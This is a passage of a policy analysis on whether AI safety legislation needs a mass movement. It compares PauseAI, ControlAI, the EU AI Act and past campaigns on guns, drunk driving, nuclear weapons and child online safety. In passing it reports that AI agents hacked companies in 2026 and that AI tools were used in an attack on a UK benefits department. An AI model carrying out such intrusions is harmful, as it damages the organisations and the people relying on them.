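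Trumbull's argument gives advocates of AI safety bills a reason to look for allies among officials, researchers and firms that would benefit from regulation or could easily comply with it. But in the climate campaign, USCAP's companies could support the bill in public while their trade associations worked against it, so a firm's endorsement is worth much more if the firm also gets its trade association to stop lobbying against the bill.

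### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed a broad AI law without a mass movement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT made most people aware of systems like it. Almost all EU legislation must start with a Commission proposal, so officials can put a subject on the agenda without any campaign. Consumer, digital rights and AI safety groups lobbied for stronger rules, mainly through meetings and expert submissions. The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

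The hardest fight was over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's proposal had focused on particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two prominent developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against the rules. With one more member state, the three governments could have blocked the law.

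Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are similar to those in an American AI safety bill, and they became law although few European voters had asked for them.

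The EU's experience may not transfer well to the United States. Most of the companies that could train such models were American, so much of the cost fell on firms with few European employees. The strongest resistance came from governments with a domestic developer to protect, which is consistent with Wilson's account of concentrated costs. American legislators face larger domestic developers, which can spend money on elections. The EU case shows that a mass movement isn't always necessary, but the EU's institutions and the location of the firms helped a good deal.

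Opponents had another chance to weaken the act after it passed. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses, which were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay was due partly to industry pressure and partly to the lateness of the technical standards that companies needed to comply. An organised membership might have resisted it. But the postponement didn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun to apply in August 2025. Those duties are the part of the act closest to an AI safety bill, and they survived without an organised membership to defend them.

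### The failures that nobody studies

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often such laws pass. Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills with diffuse benefits and no movement behind them, and ten become law. If historians write about all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, two-thirds of the bills they cover will have passed, although the true rate is 10%. Readers will also learn much more about scandals that helped a bill pass than about similar scandals that led to nothing.

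Some of the famous successes were neglected at first. In June 1962, Kefauver's drug bill had a determined sponsor but was getting little attention. Nader's and Moynihan's articles on car safety had been in print for years before a Senate subcommittee took up the issue. Comparing the same cause before and after it got public attention is better than comparing two different bills, because the sponsor and the basic case for action stay much the same. Both comparisons suggest that a good case and a committed advocate were not enough until something drew the public's attention.

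Many proposals fail without reaching a vote. The political scientist Jack Walker pointed out in *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* that legislators also exercise power when they choose which issues to debate. A bill that never gets a hearing produces no roll call and few newspaper stories, so it rarely becomes a case study.

A better test would take every bill of one kind, record how much organised support each had when it was introduced, and then track which ones passed. State AI bills would suit this, because legislatures publish the bills that never leave committee as well as those that pass. The researcher would still have to account for the fact that organisations may choose to support bills they expect to pass.

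## Who organises for AI safety laws, and what can they mobilise?

The groups that campaign mainly on AI catastrophe are small. They can offer legislators draft bills, expert witnesses and signatures, and in 2026 they began to draw a few hundred people at a time to street protests. Much larger organisations, such as trade unions, also want AI regulated, but most care more about jobs, children or corporate power than about the risks that AI safety bills address.

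### Groups that campaign on catastrophic risk

PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started it in 2023 as an online chat group. Da Rui and Fournes appealed for donations in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, citing what PauseAI had done with less than $600,000 in three years. By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

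PauseAI claims thousands of supporters and volunteers, but until 2026 it could not count how many took part in its campaigns. Its French chapter comes closest to a membership organisation, with more than 100 paying members and its own staff. Chief executive Fournes and da Rui wrote that PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive and would run out of money in October 2026 without new donations.

Some of PauseAI's best-publicised successes depended more on well-placed supporters than on large numbers of them. The British chapter got 60 politicians to sign an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, and the German chapter got 152 professors to sign a call for limits on AI.

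Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI is more radical and uses civil disobedience. Police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That November, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded.

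Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and run their own teams, an approach similar to what Hahrie Han calls organising. The group is concentrating on states likely to vote early in the presidential primaries, where volunteers can question candidates in person. It had begun forming teams by autumn 2026, but thought it was too early to know whether volunteers would stay or could manage without close direction from staff.

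PauseAI's main demand is a treaty, and Humans in Control's near-term goal is executive action by whoever becomes president in 2029. Encode, which began in 2020 as a youth group, works more directly on legislation and was one of three organisations behind SB 53. But its influence on bills comes mainly from staff who help draft and negotiate them. Volunteers and the staff who work on bills are therefore mostly in different organisations. If a committee weakens a safety bill, the staff working on it have to persuade another group's volunteers to phone legislators about the lost clause.

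### How many people turn up

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI's London protest in summer 2025 drew only a few dozen. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day.

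American protests have been about the same size. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March 2026. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports over 200 people at a second march there in July, while Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400.

*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* describes most participants as people who think AI is quite likely to kill everyone. They fit Olson's exception for followers who expect enormous benefits. Organisers may not find many more of them to recruit unless more people come to share that belief.

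Events in September 2026 suggest that beliefs can change quickly. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and a warning from researcher Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Nobody has audited that number, and signing up takes far less effort than joining. Hundreds of people marched when PauseAI UK returned to the streets of London in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. If at least 20,000 people had signed up, fewer than one in twenty marched.

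The organisers of the proposed march on Washington will schedule it only if 100,000 people pledge to come, so there is no turnout to report. A small march can "send the wrong message", they explain in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the designer of the pledge page also doubted that small protests achieve anything.

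A conditional pledge removes the risk of travelling to Washington and finding almost nobody there, but each person is still tempted to stay at home and let the other 99,999 go. Pledging also takes almost no effort until the organisers reach their target, so some people who pledge will probably not turn up. The target of 100,000 is 250 times the higher estimate of turnout at the July march in San Francisco, and if organisers wait for it, they give up the recruits that smaller marches might bring in.

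### Allies with members of their own

Unions offer their members the selective incentives that Olson thought a large group needed, and that the AI safety groups lack. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, represents about 15 million workers, who belong because a union bargains over their pay and conditions. Unions can therefore lobby on AI without recruiting anyone for that purpose. However, their main demands concern job losses, surveillance at work and a say in how employers use AI. A union might endorse a bill on catastrophic risk as a favour to an ally, but it will probably reserve its members' time for the issues that led them to join.

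Parents' groups have fewer members but very persuasive witnesses. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee, which future victims of an AI catastrophe can't do. But these parents mostly want protection for children who use chatbots.

Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has experienced lobbyists and has campaigned against large companies for half a century. Its AI work includes election deepfakes and federal preemption as well as safety. Like most public interest groups, it depends more on staff and donors than on local chapters.

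In Britain, Pull the Plug is trying to bring such causes together. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion started it in late 2025. It wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how companies develop AI. It planned a larger London march for 5 December 2026, with separate sections for trade unionists, students, climate activists and others. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists grievances such as misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but doesn't mention human extinction.

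### Briefing politicians without a large constituency

Britain is a useful test of the insider strategy because one group, ControlAI, briefed many politicians before it had much public backing. ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and doesn't organise demonstrations. In December 2024 its staff began writing to British politicians they had never met. They offered each one a briefing, then asked them to sign a short statement. The statement says that leading scientists take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, that superintelligent AI would threaten security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. Staff then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and take action in Parliament.

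By 5 May 2026, ControlAI reported 125 signatories, 93 from the House of Commons or House of Lords and 32 from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Signatories helped bring about two debates in the Lords. One signatory, Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment in the Commons that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency.

In a 2026 evaluation, lgonza and a co-author concluded that ControlAI had recruited politicians unusually quickly for a group with about three staff on the task. The evaluation wasn't independent, because both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The evaluators disclosed this and published their figures, so readers can check their conclusion.

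They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Three of the eight also asked national politicians to support a particular policy and had estimates of staff numbers:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Duration | Staff working on politicians | Signatures per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | about 3 | 23 |
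| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The evaluators concluded that direct briefings produced more signatures per staff member than grassroots campaigns such as Zero Hour. The figures don't clearly support that. Zero Hour's signatories all sat at Westminster, and if only Westminster signatories are counted, ControlAI's signatures per staff member are near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. However, ControlAI was faster, and its issue was much less familiar. Zero Hour also had help from campaigners outside Parliament, most of them volunteers.

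About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters signed a general statement afterwards. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Camp and colleagues, in which lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect on American state legislators. But ControlAI had no control group, and politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. Signing a general statement also commits politicians to less than cosponsoring a bill does.

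ControlAI also tried constituent pressure. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators estimate led directly to five to ten signatures. On that estimate, each signature took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings. The emails may also have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would not include.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask had the least efficient record in the table but was the most successful at making law. It persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and formed a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became the Climate Change Act 2008. Zero Hour has twice as many signatories as ControlAI but no law, so a long list of supportive politicians is not enough to get one passed.

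### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Public opposition is probably not the reason. A YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025 found that 87% of British adults would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the same year, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. As in America, these results show that people approve of regulation, but not that they would change their vote over it.

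A better explanation is that ControlAI mostly persuaded people who couldn't introduce a government bill. Ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, and proposals from other MPs rarely become law without ministers' help. The evaluators counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, but the figures show that ControlAI had little contact with the people who could introduce a government bill.

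In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A few weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

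Pressure from Parliament continued in November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and of any power to stop unsafe development. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

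On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that people must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four safeguards he wants other countries to agree on, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he only asked companies to cooperate. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency before it introduces a dedicated law at home.

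A cyberattack and an official warning seem to have changed Burnham's priorities. The attack disrupted the department that pays welfare benefits in late November, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had also written to him about the growing danger. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both to get Burnham "truly exercised".

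ControlAI's briefings may have made MPs more ready to respond to such events, and the surge of interest in PauseAI in September may have shown ministers that voters were worried. No one can tell from the timing how much each influence mattered.

### Do persuaded politicians need a visible constituency?

Da Rui and Fournes want more expert briefings for politicians, but argue that briefings alone won't get politicians to act. A politician who acts early on AI and turns out to be wrong looks foolish alone, but if she waits with her colleagues and things go badly, they share the blame. Industry lobbyists give her more reasons to wait. Acting becomes less risky if many constituents write to her and seem likely to remember the issue at the next election.

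Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament who spoke to PauseAI at a conference in February 2026. They say in one place that she cannot act without public support, and in another that she asked for more of it. The second version is much weaker evidence, because politicians often ask campaigners to build support, sometimes as a polite way to avoid a commitment. Bricmont is also only one politician.

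Over a hundred British politicians accepted ControlAI's case, but the government still didn't legislate. This partly supports the argument that campaigns need public pressure, though the campaign may have failed because it lacked access to ministers. PauseAI would answer that ministers also respond to voters, which the Big Ask's success makes plausible.

Da Rui and Fournes also argue that a movement has to exist before a crisis, because there won't be time to build one afterwards. The rush of sign-ups in September fits their expectation that events will bring in recruits. It is less clear whether PauseAI can turn those recruits into active members, and November's turnout is not encouraging.

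Another difficulty is that PauseAI recruits people to demand a pause, while most AI safety bills would require plans and reports from companies. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one simple demand, and that organised concern about catastrophe will help any serious safety policy. But many groups with strong local networks stayed out of the climate campaign because the compromise bill didn't excite them, and PauseAI's volunteers might feel the same about SB 53.

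### A focused movement or a broad alliance?

People worried about jobs, data centres or concentrated wealth far outnumber those who would march against extinction. Supporters of a broad alliance want to work with the larger group, and don't think everyone has to agree on which danger is worst. At the February march in London, Fournes told a crowd with very different concerns that they had all concluded that AI development should slow down. An alliance could also bring in unions and local groups that already know how to fill a meeting or visit a legislator.

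PauseAI has partly adopted this approach. In 2026 it ran a campaign that began with people's fears about jobs and then introduced catastrophic risk. The French chapter recruited six partner organisations, held demonstrations in three cities and prompted an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers. Humans in Control also talks about jobs, data centres and child safety alongside loss of control.

The main objection to a broad alliance is that it could lose focus. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. If they became the majority, they could reasonably want the group to campaign for something else. A legislator could also satisfy much of a broad alliance by protecting children or taxing data centres, without regulating the most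 dangerous models.

PauseAI controls its name and message centrally. Local groups must accept a common mission and code of conduct, and the international office can withdraw their right to use the brand. That may stop a chapter from drifting from the mission, but PauseAI has no such control over unions or climate groups, which answer to their own members. An alliance with them will probably last longest if it is built on a demand that serves several causes. Opposition to federal preemption is one such demand, because it protects state laws on children and jobs as well as on safety.

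### The case against building a mass movement

Sceptics worry that a mass movement could do harm. A movement full of left-wing groups could persuade Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause, making it harder to find sponsors in both parties. A violent act by someone on its fringes could discredit people who had nothing to do with it. PauseAI tries to reduce both risks by staying nonpartisan and refusing to work with anyone who advocates violence, but it can't stop journalists or opponents from treating all AI protesters as one group.

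The movement could also be a waste of effort. The evaluators of ControlAI found that the group won signatures quickly with three staff, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, didn't need a strong constituency. They reasonably argue that AI is different because companies and governments have so much to gain from continuing to develop it, whereas human cloning had no comparable industry behind it. The evaluators favour direct briefings, but they point out that the campaigns in their comparison that changed the law or won a referendum also had grassroots support.

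Fournes says he is at least 80% confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its current resources. PauseAI has spent about $200,000 a year, so this would take roughly $2 million a year. Clean Energy Works reportedly spent about $50 million on the American climate bill and lost, which makes his confidence hard to share. But at $2 million a year, donors could pay for the experiment and still fund expert briefings. They would learn most if PauseAI recorded how many new volunteers were still active a year later, and how many would contact a legislator about a bill that fell well short of a pause.

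## How does the AI safety coalition compare with those on other issues?

The campaigns for AI safety laws have far fewer active supporters than the movements on guns, drunk driving and nuclear weapons did, but size is a poor guide to what those movements won. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) helped to win a federal law in 1984 with perhaps 300,000 members. In 1982, opponents of the nuclear arms race brought at least 750,000 people to a single rally, but the most they got from Congress was a non-binding resolution in one chamber.

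### What to count

Coalitions can usefully be compared by their paying members, local chapters, yearly budget, electoral arm and allied institutions, and by the strength of their opponents. Chapters matter because legislators represent places, and a thousand members spread evenly across the United States come to only two or three per congressional district. An electoral arm endorses candidates and pays for advertisements, so it can punish a legislator who ignores the group. Allied institutions such as churches and unions bring in people the group didn't have to recruit. Opponents matter because a membership large enough for one issue could be far too small for another where the opposition is stronger.

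Membership is especially hard to compare. A mailing list may include anyone who ever gave an email address, and a petition lists people who agreed with one statement on one day. Only a membership roll shows who keeps paying, provided the group removes those who stop. Groups also tend to publish their largest figure. Nunnallee (1998), in *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*, claimed nearly three million "members and supporters" for the organisation she led, but it is unclear how many of them paid anything.

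The apparent size of the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons depends heavily on the measure used. In autumn 1982, about 10.7 million Americans voted for a freeze in state and local referendums, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. That summer, the campaign had delivered 2.3 million signatures and held a rally of 750,000 to a million people. Its voters outnumbered its marchers by more than ten to one, so comparing its votes with another movement's marchers would be meaningless.

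Skocpol (2003) argued in *Diminished Democracy* that thousands of new American nonprofits had appeared, but that professionals ran most of them and fewer Americans belonged to groups that met regularly. From the 1800s to the mid-1900s, large federations had combined a national office with local units across the country. Skocpol concentrated on federations that more than 1% of eligible Americans had joined, and Better Nonprofit Sector's *The role some nonprofits play in our broken democracy* lists fraternal orders, farm groups and women's clubs among them. Mattson, in *Diminished Democracy by Theda Skocpol*, explains that the advocacy groups founded since the 1960s had relatively few members and relied on foundations such as Ford and Carnegie. Skocpol contrasts them with groups such as the American Legion, a veterans' federation with local posts. The Legion drafted and championed the GI Bill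 of 1944, which paid for veterans' education.

Most AI safety groups are of the newer kind. None has close to 2.7 million members, which is about 1% of American adults. But Skocpol used the 1% threshold to choose which groups to study, not to estimate how many members a group needs to get a law passed. MADD had 300,000 members in 1984, less than 0.2% of adults.

### Guns: magazines, identity and a modest law

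Most Americans say they want stricter gun laws, but for decades they didn't build a national movement to demand them. Goss (2010) set out to explain why in *Disarmed*. Gun Culture 2.0's *Kristin Goss on the No Longer Missing Movement for Gun Control* (2015) cites her estimate that all the major gun control groups together had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association (NRA).

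Part of Goss's explanation is what Olson would call selective incentives. A Scholars Strategy Network summary of her research describes how the NRA and its allies attracted millions of dues-payers with glossy magazines, sports facilities and a social life. Gun control groups offered no such benefits and had tens of thousands of followers. AI safety groups have the same problem.

Benefits such as a magazine subscription can explain why people join a group, but not why they write to a senator. In *Firepower*, Lacombe (2021) argues that the NRA turned gun ownership into a political identity, which gave it a large, unified and active base and a lasting alliance with the Republican Party. Its editorials praised gun owners and called supporters of regulation "fanatic" and "hysterical". Members' letters to newspapers often repeated the editorials' exact words, according to Northwestern's Institute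 for Policy Research. This suggests that the NRA's most active members had adopted the identity it promoted, but people who write to newspapers aren't typical members, so the letters can't show how many others the NRA moved to act.

Goss blames the lack of a gun control movement more on the gun control side's own weaknesses than on the NRA. One weakness was its struggle to raise enough money to be what she calls a "serious counterweight", according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. In 2012 she warned that repeated massacres would not change policy unless gun control groups found new money and organised core constituencies such as women, faith leaders and police officers.

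A Senate vote soon gave her warning some support. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. By then a mother in Indiana had started Moms Demand Action, which built volunteer chapters in every state and later joined a group funded by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg.

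In June 2022, weeks after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the first major federal gun safety law in nearly 30 years. The Senate approved it 65 to 33 and the House 234 to 193, despite opposition from the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA still claimed around five million members and took in more than $200 million that year, about a thousand times what PauseAI spends.

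The difference between 2013 and 2022 fits Goss's advice, and a decade of organising may have helped to get the 2022 law passed. But other things had changed too. The NRA had spent years on lawsuits over its finances and had filed for bankruptcy in 2021. The 2022 law was also more modest. It added checks on buyers under 21 and money for state programmes, but left out the wider background checks that most people wanted and that had failed in 2013.

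### Drunk driving: a few hundred thousand members and one demand

Candy Lightner founded MADD in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins* notes that the driver had three earlier drunk-driving convictions and was on bail after a hit-and-run two days before. MADD had two chapters in its first year, about 100 by the end of 1982 and 320 by 1985, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. The group put most of its early effort into a single demand, a minimum drinking age of 21.

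States set their own drinking ages, so MADD turned to Congress to influence all of them at once. Lightner lobbied members of Congress in person while chapters sent letters and telegrams. By 1984, MADD had 300,000 members in 44 states, according to Exploros' *Effective Participation Case Study*, a school lesson. President Reagan had considered the drinking age a matter for the states, but he appointed a commission on drunk driving and then changed his mind. On 17 July 1984 he signed a law that withheld 5% of federal highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21.

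MADD's membership figure is uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* gives 650,000 members in 47 states by about 1985. With 320 chapters, that is an average of about 2,000 members per chapter, so many were probably donors who never went to a meeting. The number of chapters is better evidence of MADD's strength, because each one needed somebody to run it.

MADD also had weaker opponents than AI safety groups do. The drinking-age law mainly burdened people aged 18 to 20, who vote less than older adults, and the bars and brewers that sold to them. Congress sped up a change that several states had already begun by raising their own drinking ages.

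MADD's main strength was that its victims had names. The remedy could be only loosely connected to the victim's case. The man who killed Cari Lightner was in his forties, so a drinking age of 21 would not have stopped him. The 1962 drug law was also only loosely connected to thalidomide.

### The nuclear freeze: a mass movement without a binding law

The nuclear freeze campaign had much of what AI safety groups lack. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That autumn the campaign won referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. National polls in 1982 and 1983 put support above 70%, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012).

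On 12 June 1982, the nuclear freeze campaign held the largest political rally in American history up to that time, in New York's Central Park. The Arms Control Association puts the crowd at nearly a million, while *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, from a Macmillan textbook, gives 750,000. The marchers included war veterans, trade unionists, students and Roman Catholic bishops, so the movement had institutional allies as well as many supporters.

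The House narrowly rejected an immediate nuclear freeze in 1982, then passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes the resolution as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had added a condition that would end any freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set time. Reagan still said he could not "responsibly support" it, according to The Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The Senate rejected a freeze that October.

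Much of the movement's difficulty came from its demand for a freeze, which required an agreement with the Soviet Union that only the president could negotiate. Congress could do little by itself except refuse to pay for weapons, and a symbolic resolution let members support a popular cause without doing even that. Later in May 1983, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. Reagan had also offered the public an alternative to a freeze in March, when he proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles.

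Public pressure may still have pushed Reagan towards the talks that produced a 1987 treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, but that result came through the president's diplomacy and not through a law. PauseAI's demand for an international treaty has the same weakness as the freeze, because most legislators can only express support for it. A state legislature can enact a bill such as SB 53 by itself.

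### Child online safety: 91 senators and no law

The campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the closest comparison, because it is recent and its opponents include some of the companies that develop AI. The bill would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors, such as bullying, eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2022.

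Parents whose children had died or suffered serious harm were the bill's most prominent advocates, and some formed a group called ParentsSOS (2024). There were few of these parents. Tech Oversight's *With Public Support & Momentum at Their Backs* (2024) quotes a June 2024 New York Times report that "dozens of parents" were lobbying for the bill. *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable* (Jalonick and Ortutay, 2024) reports that the bill had stalled for several months and that its sponsors worked closely with the parents to revive it. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024.

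Microsoft, X and Snap supported KOSA, but X and Snap also belonged to NetChoice, a trade association that opposed it. Companies in the climate partnership had hedged in the same way.

The bill then reached the House, where leaders did not want it. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) reports that the majority leader, Steve Scalise, signalled that he would block a vote unless sponsors changed key provisions. Lobbyists warned conservatives that the bill would censor anti-abortion posts and warned Democrats that it would censor material for LGBTQ+ people. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had no commercial interest, also thought the bill would lead to censorship.

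One of the most active lobbyists against KOSA, whose clients included Google and NetChoice, had been Scalise's director of floor operations. Scalise had raised $198,000 from the political action committees of Amazon, Google and Meta since 2011. That is a modest sum for a party leader over 13 years, so the companies' access and arguments may have mattered more than their donations.

Fraser and Sunderland give an insider's account of the campaign in *Unflinching Hope*. More than 200 organisations joined the coalition, which advertised at a university football game in Louisiana, the home state of both Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson. Just over 100 people came to its rally at the Capitol in December. According to Fraser and Sunderland, neither leader would meet the parents. Johnson had already announced that House Republicans would wait for the Trump administration (Axios, *Johnson shuts down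 effort to pass kids online safety bill this year*, 2024), and the bill expired. The campaigners are sure the House would have passed it by a margin like the Senate's, but this can't be verified because the House never voted on it.

In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" on a list of harms, in place of a duty of care. The list omits several mental health harms that the Senate's bill covers (Bernard 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). Supporters of stronger rules won one important concession. An earlier version would have overridden similar state laws, but the version that passed sets a federal minimum and leaves stronger state laws in force ("floor preemption").

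Blumenthal called the House bill "dead in the Senate", according to Straight Arrow News' *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. A Senate committee approved a revised KOSA in August, but on 30 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that by October members in both chambers were treating the duty of care as a red line.

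On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. States had already made more progress than Congress. In August they announced a settlement, subject to court approval, in which Meta would pay up to about $17 billion and change how Facebook and Instagram treat minors.

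### Victims, chapters and a demand that legislators can meet

AI safety groups are weaker than these coalitions on most measures, and their opponents include some of the richest companies in the world. AI investors and companies also fund super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

| Issue and period | Visible support | Local organisation | Identifiable victims | Main opponents | Result |
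|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun safety, 2022 | Fewer paying members than the NRA | Volunteer chapters in every state | Yes | NRA, with about 5 million claimed members | Modest federal law |
| Drunk driving, 1984 | About 300,000 claimed members | 100 chapters in 1982, 320 by 1985 | Yes | Bars, brewers, supporters of states' rights | Federal law |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | 2.3 million signatures; 750,000 to 1 million at one rally | Town meetings and local referendums | No | President Reagan and his allies in Congress | Non-binding House resolution |
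| Child online safety, 2024–26 | Dozens of parents lobbying; more than 200 organisations | Mostly existing groups | Yes | Technology companies, House leaders, free speech groups | Rival bills in House and Senate; no federal law by November 2026 |
| AI safety, 2025–26 | At most about 400 at the largest American march | Small volunteer groups | Not of a catastrophe | Developers, investors, trade associations | Some state laws, such as SB 53; no federal law |

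Identifiable victims may matter as much as the number of supporters. A few dozen bereaved parents helped to win 91 votes in the Senate, while the freeze campaign's millions of supporters couldn't win a majority there. However, protecting children also divides the parties much less than nuclear strategy did, and the parents couldn't overcome two House leaders who disagreed with them.

AI safety groups have no victims of a catastrophe, but they could ask people harmed in smaller incidents to testify, such as staff at the companies that AI agents hacked in 2026. Those witnesses would be less moving than a bereaved parent, but what happened to them is closer to what safety bills are meant to prevent than chatbots' harms to children are.

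Local chapters are easier to copy. Within five years MADD had 320 of them, whose members could write to their own representatives. The KOSA campaign had to bring its case to Louisiana from outside the state. An AI safety group with a few dozen active members in a committee chair's district might achieve more than one with thousands of names spread across the country. But MADD was hundreds of times larger than any American protest about AI, so its success doesn't show that a very small group with well-placed chapters would be enough.

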